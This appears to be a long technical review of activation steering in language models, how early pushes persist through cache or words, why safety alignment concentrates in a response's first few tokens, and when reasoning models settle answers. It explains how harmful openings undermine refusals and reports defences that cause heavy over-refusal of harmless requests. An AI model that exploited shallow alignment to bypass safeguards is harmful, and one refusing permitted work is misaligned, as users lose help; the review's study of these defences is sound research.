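| Tokens steered | Refusals if only early pushes work | Refusals if late pushes work too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| First five | 85% | 85% |
| All | 88% | 88% |
| Five tokens from token 50 | 25% | 85% |

The studies of duration provide evidence like that in the first three rows, which are the same in both cases, and only the last row distinguishes the two cases. The single-step experiment by He and colleagues did move a push later, but many of their responses were too short for a late push to happen.

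The smaller loss of accuracy doesn't show that steering works better at the start of a response than in the middle, either. The loss is probably smaller largely because the intervention steers few tokens, which would also be true of steering five tokens in the middle.

Dynamic Activation Composition, one of the adaptive methods that Zhu and Zhu tested, sets its strength at each step by using KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without a push. Zhu and Zhu point out that earlier work with this method found most of the steering concentrated near the start. A push can make little difference later on for two reasons. After "Sorry, I cannot", a push towards refusal changes little because the model is already refusing. Partway through a set of harmful instructions, it might change little because it is too weak to turn the model towards refusal. When the method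 has already steered the run, early concentration doesn't show which reason applies.

A direct test would compare a five-token push at the start with a five-token push after the model has written 50 tokens without steering. Each push would need a direction suited to its position and enough of the response left after it.

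## What carries an early push forward

Zhu and Zhu's brief pushes could affect the last line of a long solution. Either the altered KV cache or the altered words could have carried the effect that far, and their experiments don't distinguish the two.

### Swapping caches and words

Without an intervention, the text determines the cache, so the two have no separate effects. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) compared ordinary cached generation with a slower method that recomputes everything from the text at each step. With greedy decoding, each of the six models produced the same 30 tokens under both methods. The cache can hold information missing from the visible text only if someone edits the model's states or hides part of the text.

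An experimenter can separate the two by combining either cache with either text. To get the steered text with an original cache, they paste the steered words into a fresh, unsteered run. To get the original text with a steered cache, they apply the push while making the model process the unsteered words. In every case the model then continues many times without further steering. These invented refusal rates show what each explanation predicts:

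| Cache | Text | If the words carry the effect | If the cache carries it | If each carries part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Original | Steered | 85% | 20% | 55% |
| Steered | Original | 20% | 85% | 55% |
| Steered | Steered | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The experimenter has to swap early. Suppose the push acts only on the last prompt token and the swap comes after 20 generated tokens. The altered cache may have influenced tokens 2 to 20, so in a test that pastes in all 20, some of the effect attributed to the words may come from the cache. Swapping after token 1 avoids this.

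The steered cache also has to include more than the steered token's own entry. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) studied prompts containing a field, such as an order's status, that determines the model's decision. After the model had processed the prompt, updating the field's own cache entry to a new value made little difference, because that entry accounted for less than 1% of the decision. The model had already computed "deny" from the order's shipped status and stored this conclusion in the entries of later tokens. A push could spread in the same way, so restoring only the steered token's entry might leave the effect in place.

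No study seems to have run all four combinations for refusal, tone or answer format, the behaviours where brief pushes have worked. The closest is an experiment on rhyme, described below. Several other studies cover one or two of the combinations.

### Editing the cache directly

Belitsky and colleagues used their one-time cache edit to make models reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts containing solved examples, one with reasoning written by GPT-4o and the other with only the final answers. They recorded the keys and values at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gave a key vector Sᵏ and a value vector Sᵛ for every layer. After the model had read a new prompt, they changed one token's entry:

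K* = K + cᵏSᵏ and V* = V + cᵛSᵛ

For Llama-3.2-1B, the best strengths were about 0.3 for the keys and 6 for the values. Since the model doesn't process old entries again, the researchers could edit every layer without one edit feeding into the next.

The edit made responses much longer. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 297 tokens with it, compared with 156 without steering and 175 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. On GSM8K, four of six models improved and two got worse, all by less than 1.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 66.2% to 73.6% on a set of MATH problems, and from 40.4% to 45.0% on a hard subset of GPQA.

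Belitsky and colleagues also built vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested them on a model with 360 million parameters. The intended style appeared in 90% to 95% of responses for numbered steps, causal chains and analogies, but in only 35% and 15% for two less common styles.

The edit doesn't change the prompt's words, so its first effect must come through the cache. Later effects may come from the text the model has already written. All the responses steered towards analogies began with "Just like", and a model that has written those words will probably finish the analogy without the edit. An experimenter could check this by removing the edit after the first few tokens.

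*Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes a similar one-time edit that changes only the values, because the way models encode position makes adding to the keys destructive. When Belitsky and colleagues varied the key strength between 0 and 0.4 in tests on Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy changed little, so the edited values probably produce most of the effect in their method too.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) is a cleaner test of what a cache can hold because it kept the words fixed. The researchers steered the middle 22 layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed a prewritten message and reply, then removed the steering and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The model could detect past injections even though the words were the same with and without them, so the cache must have kept some trace of them. But a model could detect a push without changing its behavior to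 match, and this push covered a whole exchange and about a third of the model's layers.

Cached states can also matter a great deal when they hold information no longer available in the text. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains models to summarise a stretch of reasoning and then hides the original from later tokens. The model computes the summary's cache entries while it can still read the original. Recomputing those entries from the summary alone lowered performance by 15 percentage points, although the words were the same. In an ordinary response, the earlier text stays readable, so the cache may add less.

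### Strong pushes that barely reach later tokens

The strongest evidence against a large cache effect comes from Vitenko, whose method, VERS, shortens reasoning by discouraging doubt. Reasoning models often begin a new paragraph with "Wait" and check their work again. Vitenko trained one network to describe a model's internal state in words and another to rebuild a state from a description. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict that the solution would simply continue. The steering direction was the average change in the rebuilt state. On the GSM8K test, steering Qwen3-1.7B at paragraph breaks reduced tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

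This method steers about 36 paragraph breaks in an answer, and every edited state stays in the cache, so the edits could build up. To measure this, Vitenko took 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in all, and ran the same text through the model twice, once with the pushes and once without. In the four-way comparison, these runs cover the steered text with each of the two caches.

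About 1% of the tokens came immediately after a steered break, and the push typically changed their probability by a factor of 793. The push could reach the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio between the probabilities with and without the push was 1.00. 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 were above 10. So apart from the token right after each push, nearly all the influence on the answer must have come through the words.

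This test could still have missed some cache effects. The 0.9% of tokens outside the range amount to about 22 per answer, and a few of them could be forking points. A ratio near 1 can also accompany a sizeable change in the probability of other tokens. If the written token's probability falls from 95% to 80%, the ratio is 0.84, but the combined probability of all other tokens has quadrupled. Both runs also used text that steering had already shaped, and the cache might matter more with the original text, which still contains the doubts.

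A push with such a short reach has to come again at each new decision, but the first one doesn't have to come early. On 200 development questions, Vitenko varied the point at which steering could begin:

| Steering allowed from | Tokens saved |
|---|---|
| First paragraph break | 48.6% |
| Token 256 | 51.5% |
| Token 512 | 46.9% |
| Token 1,024 | 44.2% |

Unsteered responses averaged 3,856 tokens, so even the latest start of steering usually left plenty of reasoning to shorten. The model can start expressing doubt at any paragraph break, so a late push can still affect whether it does so at the next one.

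### The state one step later

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, concludes that steering has to be repeated to keep its effect. Morise fed Llama-3.1-8B a prepared text token by token and applied a single push at layer 16. Morise then used sparse autoencoders to record which features were active and measured how far this pattern was from the pattern in a set of target texts.

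The push changed the pattern at layer 16 and the higher layers in the same step. One step later, the curve at layer 16 had almost the same shape, but mainly because the measurement covered four tokens and still included the pushed one. Morise therefore infers that little carried over. A second version used the model's own choice instead of the prepared token at the pushed step. The results were very similar, which suggests that changing one word also had little effect on the next state.

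The first version probably couldn't have detected an effect through the cache. A push added after layer 16 changes cached entries only in the layers above it. The next token's state at layer 16 depends on the layers up to that point, whose entries are unchanged, so the push can't affect that state when the text is fixed. This is an inference from the architecture, and it assumes that Morise pushed and measured at the same point in the layer, as the description implies. Measuring the next token at layers 20 to 31 would be a better test.

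The second version allows the changed word to have an effect, but only on the next step and only as an average over many texts. The effect of a word such as "Sorry" may not show until the model has written the rest of the sentence. Morise's conclusion may hold for some behaviours, but Zhu and Zhu's brief pushes show that it isn't a general rule.

### Planning a rhyme

A push might also give the model a plan, such as a word to reach later. The model would still have to keep the plan in its states, so planning is not a third carrier alongside the cache and the text. If the model has a plan, it should also change the words leading up to the target to prepare for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls this backward planning, and uses forward planning to mean that an internal state causes a particular later word or concept.

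A simple case is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". In examples where models had failed to write "an", boosting the features for the planned word made "an" much more likely. Of the models studied in detail, only the largest, Qwen3-14B, chose "an" reliably without this boost.

Hanna and Ameisen then gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and had them write the second. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too. The steered lines from these two models diverged from the originals sooner than random sampling would explain, but those from the two smallest models did not.

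To see whether the changed words were preparing for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from each line and had the model supply it, with and without steering. This is close to a full four-way comparison:

| State at the end of the first line | Second line without its last word | Result in the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Old rhyme nearly 100% of the time |
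| Original | Steered | Old rhyme about 60% of the time |
| Steered | Original | New rhyme about as often as with the steered line |
| Steered | Steered | New rhyme about 40% of the time |

The figure of nearly 100% is inflated because the test included only couplets that the model had originally rhymed correctly. Even so, the new rhyme came mainly from the steered state rather than the new words. Hanna and Ameisen see no strong backward planning here, although the larger models show a slight trend towards it.

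They also traced how the rhyme reaches the end of the second line. Near the end of that line, certain features direct attention back to the end of the first line and bring the rhyming sound forward. When the researchers suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly. The effect passes through the cache here because the information stays at one position until the model uses it for a later token.

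The comparison leaves out the one word that reveals the new rhyme, so the text is less able to carry the effect. In a steered refusal, by contrast, the first word may already reveal the outcome.

Another of their experiments shows how little a single position may control, even when its state partly predicts the outcome. The model read the first sentence of a story and had to add a sentence introducing a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the prompt's final token could predict the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced that token's state, at every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal, and this also forced the first word of the response to match the other prompt. Yet the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all.

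### Steering reasoning that has no words

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. They feed their internal state, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) compared steering in these models with steering in versions that reason in words. They trained both kinds on the same data and steered at layer 16 to change the sentiment, political stance or truthfulness of the response.

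In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a different sentiment succeeded in 46% of cases with written reasoning but in only 3% with continuous thoughts. A weaker push doesn't explain the difference, because in a check on the political task, the strongest push moved the state by 13.4 standard deviations in the continuous model and 11.9 in the written-reasoning model. A probe could also still read the relevant information from the continuous thoughts, with an AUC of at least 0.84.

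If written words normally carry a push, their absence from continuous thoughts could explain part of this result, but not all of it. Huang and Qi also pushed only at the last reasoning position and measured the probabilities for the start of the answer, which leaves almost no room for new text. The effect was still 27 to 70 times weaker with continuous thoughts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 9 to 14 times weaker in Llama-2-7B.

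The change from thoughts to words may be the weak point. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's next-token probabilities shifted 15 to 24 times as much at that boundary as between one thought and the next, whereas the transition from written reasoning to the answer was smooth. The two versions also have different weights, so the form of reasoning may not be the only cause.

### Why the results differ

These experiments used different models, tasks and pushes, and none varied the relevant factors one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

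An early push probably lasts when the model needs information from the steered position to generate later tokens. The end of a line of verse contains the sound that a later word has to match, so the model attends to it again. A push against doubt concerns how the next paragraph begins, and once the model has written that opening, it may not need anything more from the steered position. Paragraph breaks may still be good places to store information, since *Models Take Notes at Prefill* found conclusions stored at delimiters.

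The layer may matter too. Cache steering changes the cache entries in every layer, but Vitenko's pushes at layer 20 of 28 leave the entries in the first 20 layers unchanged, so any later computation that relies on those entries proceeds as before.

Differences in strength alone don't explain the small cache effect in VERS, because each push was as large as the state itself. The edited entries also share the model's attention with other entries. The 789 answers averaged about 2,450 tokens, so 36 edited entries would receive about 1.5% of the attention if it were spread evenly over an answer. An edit at the end of a short prompt could get a much larger share while the model chooses its first few words, and those words may then carry the effect further.

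What carries an early push forward may depend on the behaviour. The opening words alone could be enough to sustain a refusal. They are a less obvious explanation for the format of an answer written thousands of tokens later, so the key-value cache may matter more there, unless the push also changes the notation in the first lines and the model keeps using it. If the cache does matter more for answer format, pasting the opening of a steered response into an unsteered run should preserve a refusal more reliably than an answer format.

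## Refusals and the first few tokens of a response

Chat models tend to open their refusals with a few stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports how two chat models responded to 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

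These openings can make even a model without safety training mostly safe. Qi and colleagues gave the same requests to base models, which have had no such training, and supplied the first words of each response. GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful:

| Opening words supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
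| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models learn from ordinary text that somebody who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to help. Safety training could therefore produce refusals just by making such openings likely, without changing what the model would write after a different opening. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*. It is weak because a response that begins by complying also tends to continue that way.

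### Comparing two models position by position

To see where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model on the same fixed text:

1. They paired each harmful request with a harmful answer from another model.
2. They gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and recorded each model's probabilities for token k.
3. They calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, summing over every token v in the vocabulary.
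4. They averaged the result over all the pairs and repeated the calculation at each position.

The formula for step 3 is

KLₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v) × ln(P_chat(v) / P_base(v))

Suppose that at the first position the chat model gives 98% to refusing and 2% to complying, while the base model gives 5% and 95%. The divergence is 2.84. If at a later position the chat model gives 65% and 35% to two words, and the base model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is only 0.005.

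In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

The fixed text is a harmful answer, so a low divergence late in the text means that the chat model, partway through such an answer, predicts the next token much as the base model would. Training has done little to make it break off the answer at any given token. But a small change at each token can matter over a whole response. If training raised the chance of breaking off from 0.01% to 1% at every token, the divergence at each position would rise by only about 0.04, but the chance of breaking off within 100 tokens would rise from 1% to 63%.

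KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the tokens on which a student model and its safer teacher differed. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of them and accounted for 48.3% of the divergence, so more than half of the divergence came from function words and other differences of style. Bach and colleagues likewise found that the tokens a base model favoured more than its chat version were mostly punctuation and formatting. They treat these tokens as signs of incomplete learning, but the base model will favour some tokens more wherever the two models differ, because each model's probabilities add up to 1.

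The effects of position and wording are also hard to separate, because a word such as "Sorry" mostly occurs at the start of a response. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates them by subtracting the average divergence at the positions where a word appears from the divergence for that word. The remainder is due to the word rather than its position.

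### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues point out that the usual training methods do little to shape a model's behaviour beyond the opening of a response. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses written by people, who don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

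By the chain rule, a model that gives zero probability to the first token of a harmful answer gives zero probability to the whole answer, even if it would complete the answer with probability 1 after that token.

Bach and colleagues propose that the training signal weakens at later positions because later tokens depend on longer stretches of text. This is less persuasive as a general explanation, since standard fine-tuning gives the model a direct error signal for every token in the example, and a longer context needn't weaken it.

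*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a better reason: after the opening of a refusal, the base model can already predict much of the rest. Fine-tuning raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, 1 − p is 0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 99% after "I cannot fulfill your", 1 − p is only 0.01.

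#### The formal version

Lyu and colleagues define alignment as shallow if, for any small tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, there are two positions t₁ ≤ t₂ such that:

- before t₁, the KL divergence between the training data and the trained model is below ε₁;
- after t₂, the distance between the next-token probabilities of the trained model and the base model is below ε₂.

The main assumption is *autoregressive consistency*. For any small ε, there must be a position after which the base model gives every next token in the training responses, both harmful responses and refusals, a probability above 1 − ε.

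The proof starts with the softmax function. When one token has a probability of at least 1 − ε, changing the scores a little barely changes the probabilities. More exactly, the squared size of the matrix of derivatives is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is less than 2ε. If C limits how strongly the scores respond to the model's weights, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than

C√(2ε)

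Lyu and colleagues apply this to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They conclude that the training gradient comes mainly from early positions in both methods. They then show that the probabilities at late positions stay close to the base model's over several training steps if the steps are small enough.

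#### How well the assumptions hold

Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than close to 1. They describe this as support for a "soft" version of the assumption, since open-ended text usually allows several good next words.

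At a probability of 0.5, however, the bound becomes C√1 = C, which gives no reduction. The simpler calculation is more informative. An average probability of 0.5 means an average push of 0.5 on the scores of the later tokens, about half of the largest possible push. The measurement therefore supports the claim that the signal is weaker at later positions, but not that it vanishes.

There are also far more late tokens than early ones. Even with 99% certainty, the bound allows each late token a gradient of up to 0.14C, so 300 of them could together outweigh a handful at the start. The concentration result holds only if ε is small compared with the length of the response.

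The result for several steps requires the total amount of training to stay within a limit proportional to √(ε + ε₂) − √ε. With ε₂ = 0.1, this allows about 3.4 times as much training when ε is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. A developer can therefore train for longer before the later tokens change much if the continuation is predictable. However, the theorem assumes that training succeeds at the opening, and it doesn't show that ordinary training stays within the limit.

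### Training a model to turn back

If a model learns little from later tokens because it can predict them, it should learn more from an unexpected turn late in the text. Qi and colleagues had already tried this with *safety recovery examples*, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each made from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came immediately half of the time, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They trained the model to predict only the refusal, and mixed in harmless requests with the model's original replies to preserve its other behaviour.

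The change reached much further into the response. The share of responses that turned out harmful fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when they already contained five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when they contained 40. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. These results fit the critical-window account, in which such training makes a harmful opening weaker evidence of a harmful ending. But the tests didn't go beyond the 100 tokens that the training covered, so they don't show how the model would behave much later.

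A second experiment instead protected the opening of the response from change during further training. Such training can weaken refusals even when its data are harmless. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes at the first five tokens and a weak one on later tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%. The summaries were nearly as good, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7. Ordinary training on the same task raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the penalty had little increase to prevent.

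The order of training also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training reduced the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Over positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. In natural logarithms, these reductions make a typical token about 27 and 8,100 times less likely. Even the baseline had some effect beyond the opening, so training can be more or less shallow.

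Bach and colleagues changed the later tokens without retraining the model. At every decoding step, they compared the chat model with its base model and lowered the chat model's score for each token that the base model scored higher, in proportion to the difference. For responses that had begun harmfully, this cut the share of harmful outcomes from 47.5% to 0.2%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. Because they applied the correction at every step, the result doesn't show how late the correction could start and still work.

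### Putting an explicit decision before the answer

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short early passage will largely determine the response, and train the model to use that passage to decide whether to comply. In every turn, the model first writes a line about the user's intent, then a line with its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. The method is for conversations in which a harmful aim emerges over several turns.

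Ma and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the decision in the final turn matches the known type of conversation and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, averaged over five tests, and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused in two others, XSTest and XSB:

| Model | Version | Safe responses | Wrongly refused, XSTest | Wrongly refused, XSB |
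|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New format, no training | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New format, trained | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | New format, no training | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | New format, trained | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless XSB requests, though Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest. A second version of the training lets the model redirect the user safely and rewards it based on another model's judgement of the reply. With this version, 92.9% of Llama's responses and 87.6% of Qwen's were safe, but the models still refused 50.0% and 42.6% of the XSB requests, respectively.

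The decision line seems to control the reply. In tests on 104 conversations, the researchers replaced the model's assessment and decision with a standard text ending in REFUSE, and even the untrained models gave only safe replies. In Llama, removing the decision line from the format reduced safety more than any other change they tried, while removing the assessment had a much smaller effect. Training only on the tokens up to the decision still produced a robust model, though it refused more harmless requests.

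Training also changed the reply, since the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones even when the label was wrong. Later in the reply, training gave Llama substantial extra protection but Qwen3 very little.

Ma and colleagues also report that the KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions peaks near the decision and then fades. This evidence is limited because they measured the divergence on replies from the original model, which answers directly and writes no decision line. They took the position of the decision from different texts, so the peak doesn't show what happens when a model writes its decision.

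### Spreading the difference along the response

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make safety training affect a reasoning model's whole response. They reward the model for recognising a harmful request in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice. They also train the model on maths, code and other reasoning tasks. When a safety update would worsen performance on these tasks, they remove the conflicting part of the update.

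Sun and colleagues measured the depth of the change by averaging the KL divergence from the base model at each position, using all responses long enough to reach it. The divergence stayed high along the response on safety data and low on general data.

For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. In the full 671-billion-parameter model, the share of responses whose reasoning recognised the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The share of safe final answers had less room to improve, and rose from 94.6% to 98.8%.

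These gains came with many unnecessary refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced that rate to 22.3%, but the average on two safety tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

A sustained divergence doesn't show that the outcome is settled later in the response. The method first trains the model to follow a fixed pattern of assessing the request, identifying and justifying a concern, refusing, and suggesting an alternative. This would change the wording at many positions even if the outcome were already settled at the first token. The average at a late position also excludes responses that have already ended, so different parts of the curve describe different sets of responses. Resampling from successive points in the response would better test when the outcome is settled.

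Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran such a test on four other reasoning models. They cut the reasoning off at several points and sampled eight final responses from each point. They scored each set of responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1 and complete agreement scores 0. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, about the score of a 95-to-5 split, so whether the model would refuse was usually close to settled by then.

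Ri and colleagues could also predict the outcome from the model's state at the first reasoning token, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. Predictions from the word itself were near chance, so an early decision in these models doesn't depend on opening with "Sorry". Part of the signal probably reflects differences between requests, since the test used one response to each. Existing safety methods that aim to make models deliberate mostly made them refuse more often. The study did not include SAVeR², so SAVeR² may still move the decision later.

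### What comes from training

When a model generates text one token at a time, from left to right, its opening can influence everything after it. The tendency to continue in the same direction comes from learning to predict coherent text, and base models have it before any safety training. Developers could hardly remove it entirely, because models also need it to stay on topic and finish their sentences.

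How strongly a response's opening determines whether the response is safe depends on later training. Qi and colleagues changed this in an existing model with 256 recovery examples. The model still conditioned on every earlier token, but it was now likely to refuse after a harmful beginning. Ma and colleagues changed which early tokens determine whether the model refuses, and the rest of the reply still followed from those tokens.

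The best time to push a model towards refusal may therefore depend on its training. Zhu and Zhu's brief pushes worked at the start of the response, where ordinary safety training has its largest effect. A model trained to recover might also respond to an equally strong push 50 tokens into a harmful answer, because switching to a refusal is already a likely continuation. An experimenter could test this by applying the same late push to a model before and after recovery training.

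## When the answer is settled in a chain of reasoning

Ri and colleagues found that reasoning models usually settle whether to refuse within the first fifth of their reasoning. The answer to a maths problem may be settled later, because the model often needs the reasoning to find it. If the model finds the answer halfway through and spends the rest of the text checking it, an intervention in the second half may come too late to change it.

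### Cutting the reasoning short

The usual way to look for that point is the truncation test, in which researchers cut the reasoning off and make the model answer at once. In resampling, by contrast, the model continues freely from the cut. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trace the truncation test to work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, apply it after every sentence:

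1. The model solves a problem, and the researchers split its reasoning into n sentences.
2. They keep the first i sentences, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and for most tasks add the words "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. The model completes the answer by greedy decoding.
4. The researchers check whether this answer matches the one the model gives after all its reasoning. They also record its confidence pᵢ, based on the probability of the answer's first token.
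5. They repeat this for every i from 0, which means no reasoning, to n.

The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the value of i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

If confidence goes from 10% to 15%, 85% and 90% over three sentences, the boundary is the second sentence.

Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition maths (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). In gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, confidence was mostly near its starting or final level. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually appeared abruptly.

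The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, confidence in every trace stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with the full reasoning. The models wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so expressions of doubt are a poor sign that the answer is not yet settled.

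Before the boundary, the models were sometimes confident in a different answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's solutions with such a temporary answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without one. Separate solutions to the same problem often had the same temporary answers, which suggests that these answers depend on the problem and aren't just random.

#### Which solutions count

Scalena and colleagues left out three kinds of solution:

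- those where the model already answered correctly without reasoning;
- those where reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points;
- those where a different answer along the way began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 can both begin with "4".

The first rule removes many of the cases where the answer was available from the start, and the second favours solutions with a large rise. The results therefore describe problems where reasoning clearly helps, and can't show how often models have the answer before they begin. The third rule matters little on average, since such overlaps affected about 9% of solutions. However, they affected 57% of Gemma's solutions on AIME 2025.

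Every solution has a largest rise, even if confidence climbs gradually. The ratio of 4.6 is good evidence of a real jump, but it comes from one model on one set of problems. It is also somewhat unclear what jumps, because the main text describes pᵢ as confidence in any answer, while an appendix treats it as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first description, the largest rise could mark a confident wrong guess. This didn't happen in the AIME solutions used in the next test, where the text up to the boundary always reproduced the final answer.

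#### Altering the numbers on either side

In that test, Scalena and colleagues changed a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by between 1 and 5, up or down, and then forced an answer. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary, later text removed | Altered after the boundary, all text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
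| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions give the model different amounts of text. The first includes only the damaged part, without later checks that might repair the damage. The second includes the intact earlier part, which was enough to produce the answer by itself, plus the damaged remainder. A fairer comparison would keep the whole text in both conditions and alter the same number of figures in each.

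The boundary sentence may also state the answer outright. AIME answers are whole numbers, so if the sentence ends in "204" and the alteration changes it to "207", the model may copy the wrong number. Such copying could cause some of the damage in the first condition.

The text after the boundary usually doesn't change the answer, but it can. Scalena and colleagues conclude that this text has little or no influence, yet altering half the numbers in it changed 28% of answers, even though the intact earlier part would have produced the original answer every time.

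#### Stopping at the boundary

Testing every sentence takes too many passes for everyday use. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a small probe to detect from the model's internal states whether the model had reached its final answer. They stopped the reasoning once the probe had detected this for k sentences in a row. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its full accuracy with k = 1 and used 39% fewer reasoning tokens. With k = 5, it kept 98% and used 26% fewer. Cutting every solution at a fixed percentage of its length gave lower accuracy at every level of token savings.

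The abstract reports token savings of up to 55%, while the conclusion gives 35%. The higher figure is the median for Gemma on MATH-500 and for Qwen on its best task other than MATH-500. The lower figure matches the savings for gpt-oss-20b. The benefit also varied by task. On ZebraLogic, stopping gpt-oss-20b early saved only 6% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

### Forced answers and free continuations

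The truncation test measures which answer a model gives if it has to stop, whereas a settled outcome depends on where free continuations lead. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines a quantity for each:

- πₜ is the probability that the answer is correct if the model has to give it after step t.
- Φₜ is the probability that the final answer is correct if the model continues freely from step t.

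Φₜ is a martingale, like the probability of refusal in the earlier examples, so its expected next value equals its current value. The forced-answer probability πₜ need not be a martingale. Its expected change at the next step, called the *drift*, is positive when more reasoning is expected to improve the forced answer and negative when it is expected to make it worse. Φₜ and πₜ are guaranteed to be equal only at the end, when the current answer becomes the final one.

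Suppose a model can reliably multiply two six-digit numbers if it writes out the steps, but not otherwise. Before it writes anything, it is already almost certain to reach the right answer, so Φ₀ is close to 1. But if researchers cut off its working anywhere before the last line or two, it will guess wrong. The truncation test would therefore place the boundary near the end, although the outcome was settled from the start.

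The test can also date the commitment too early. A model might give the right answer 90% of the time if forced to stop, but often change that answer if it continues.

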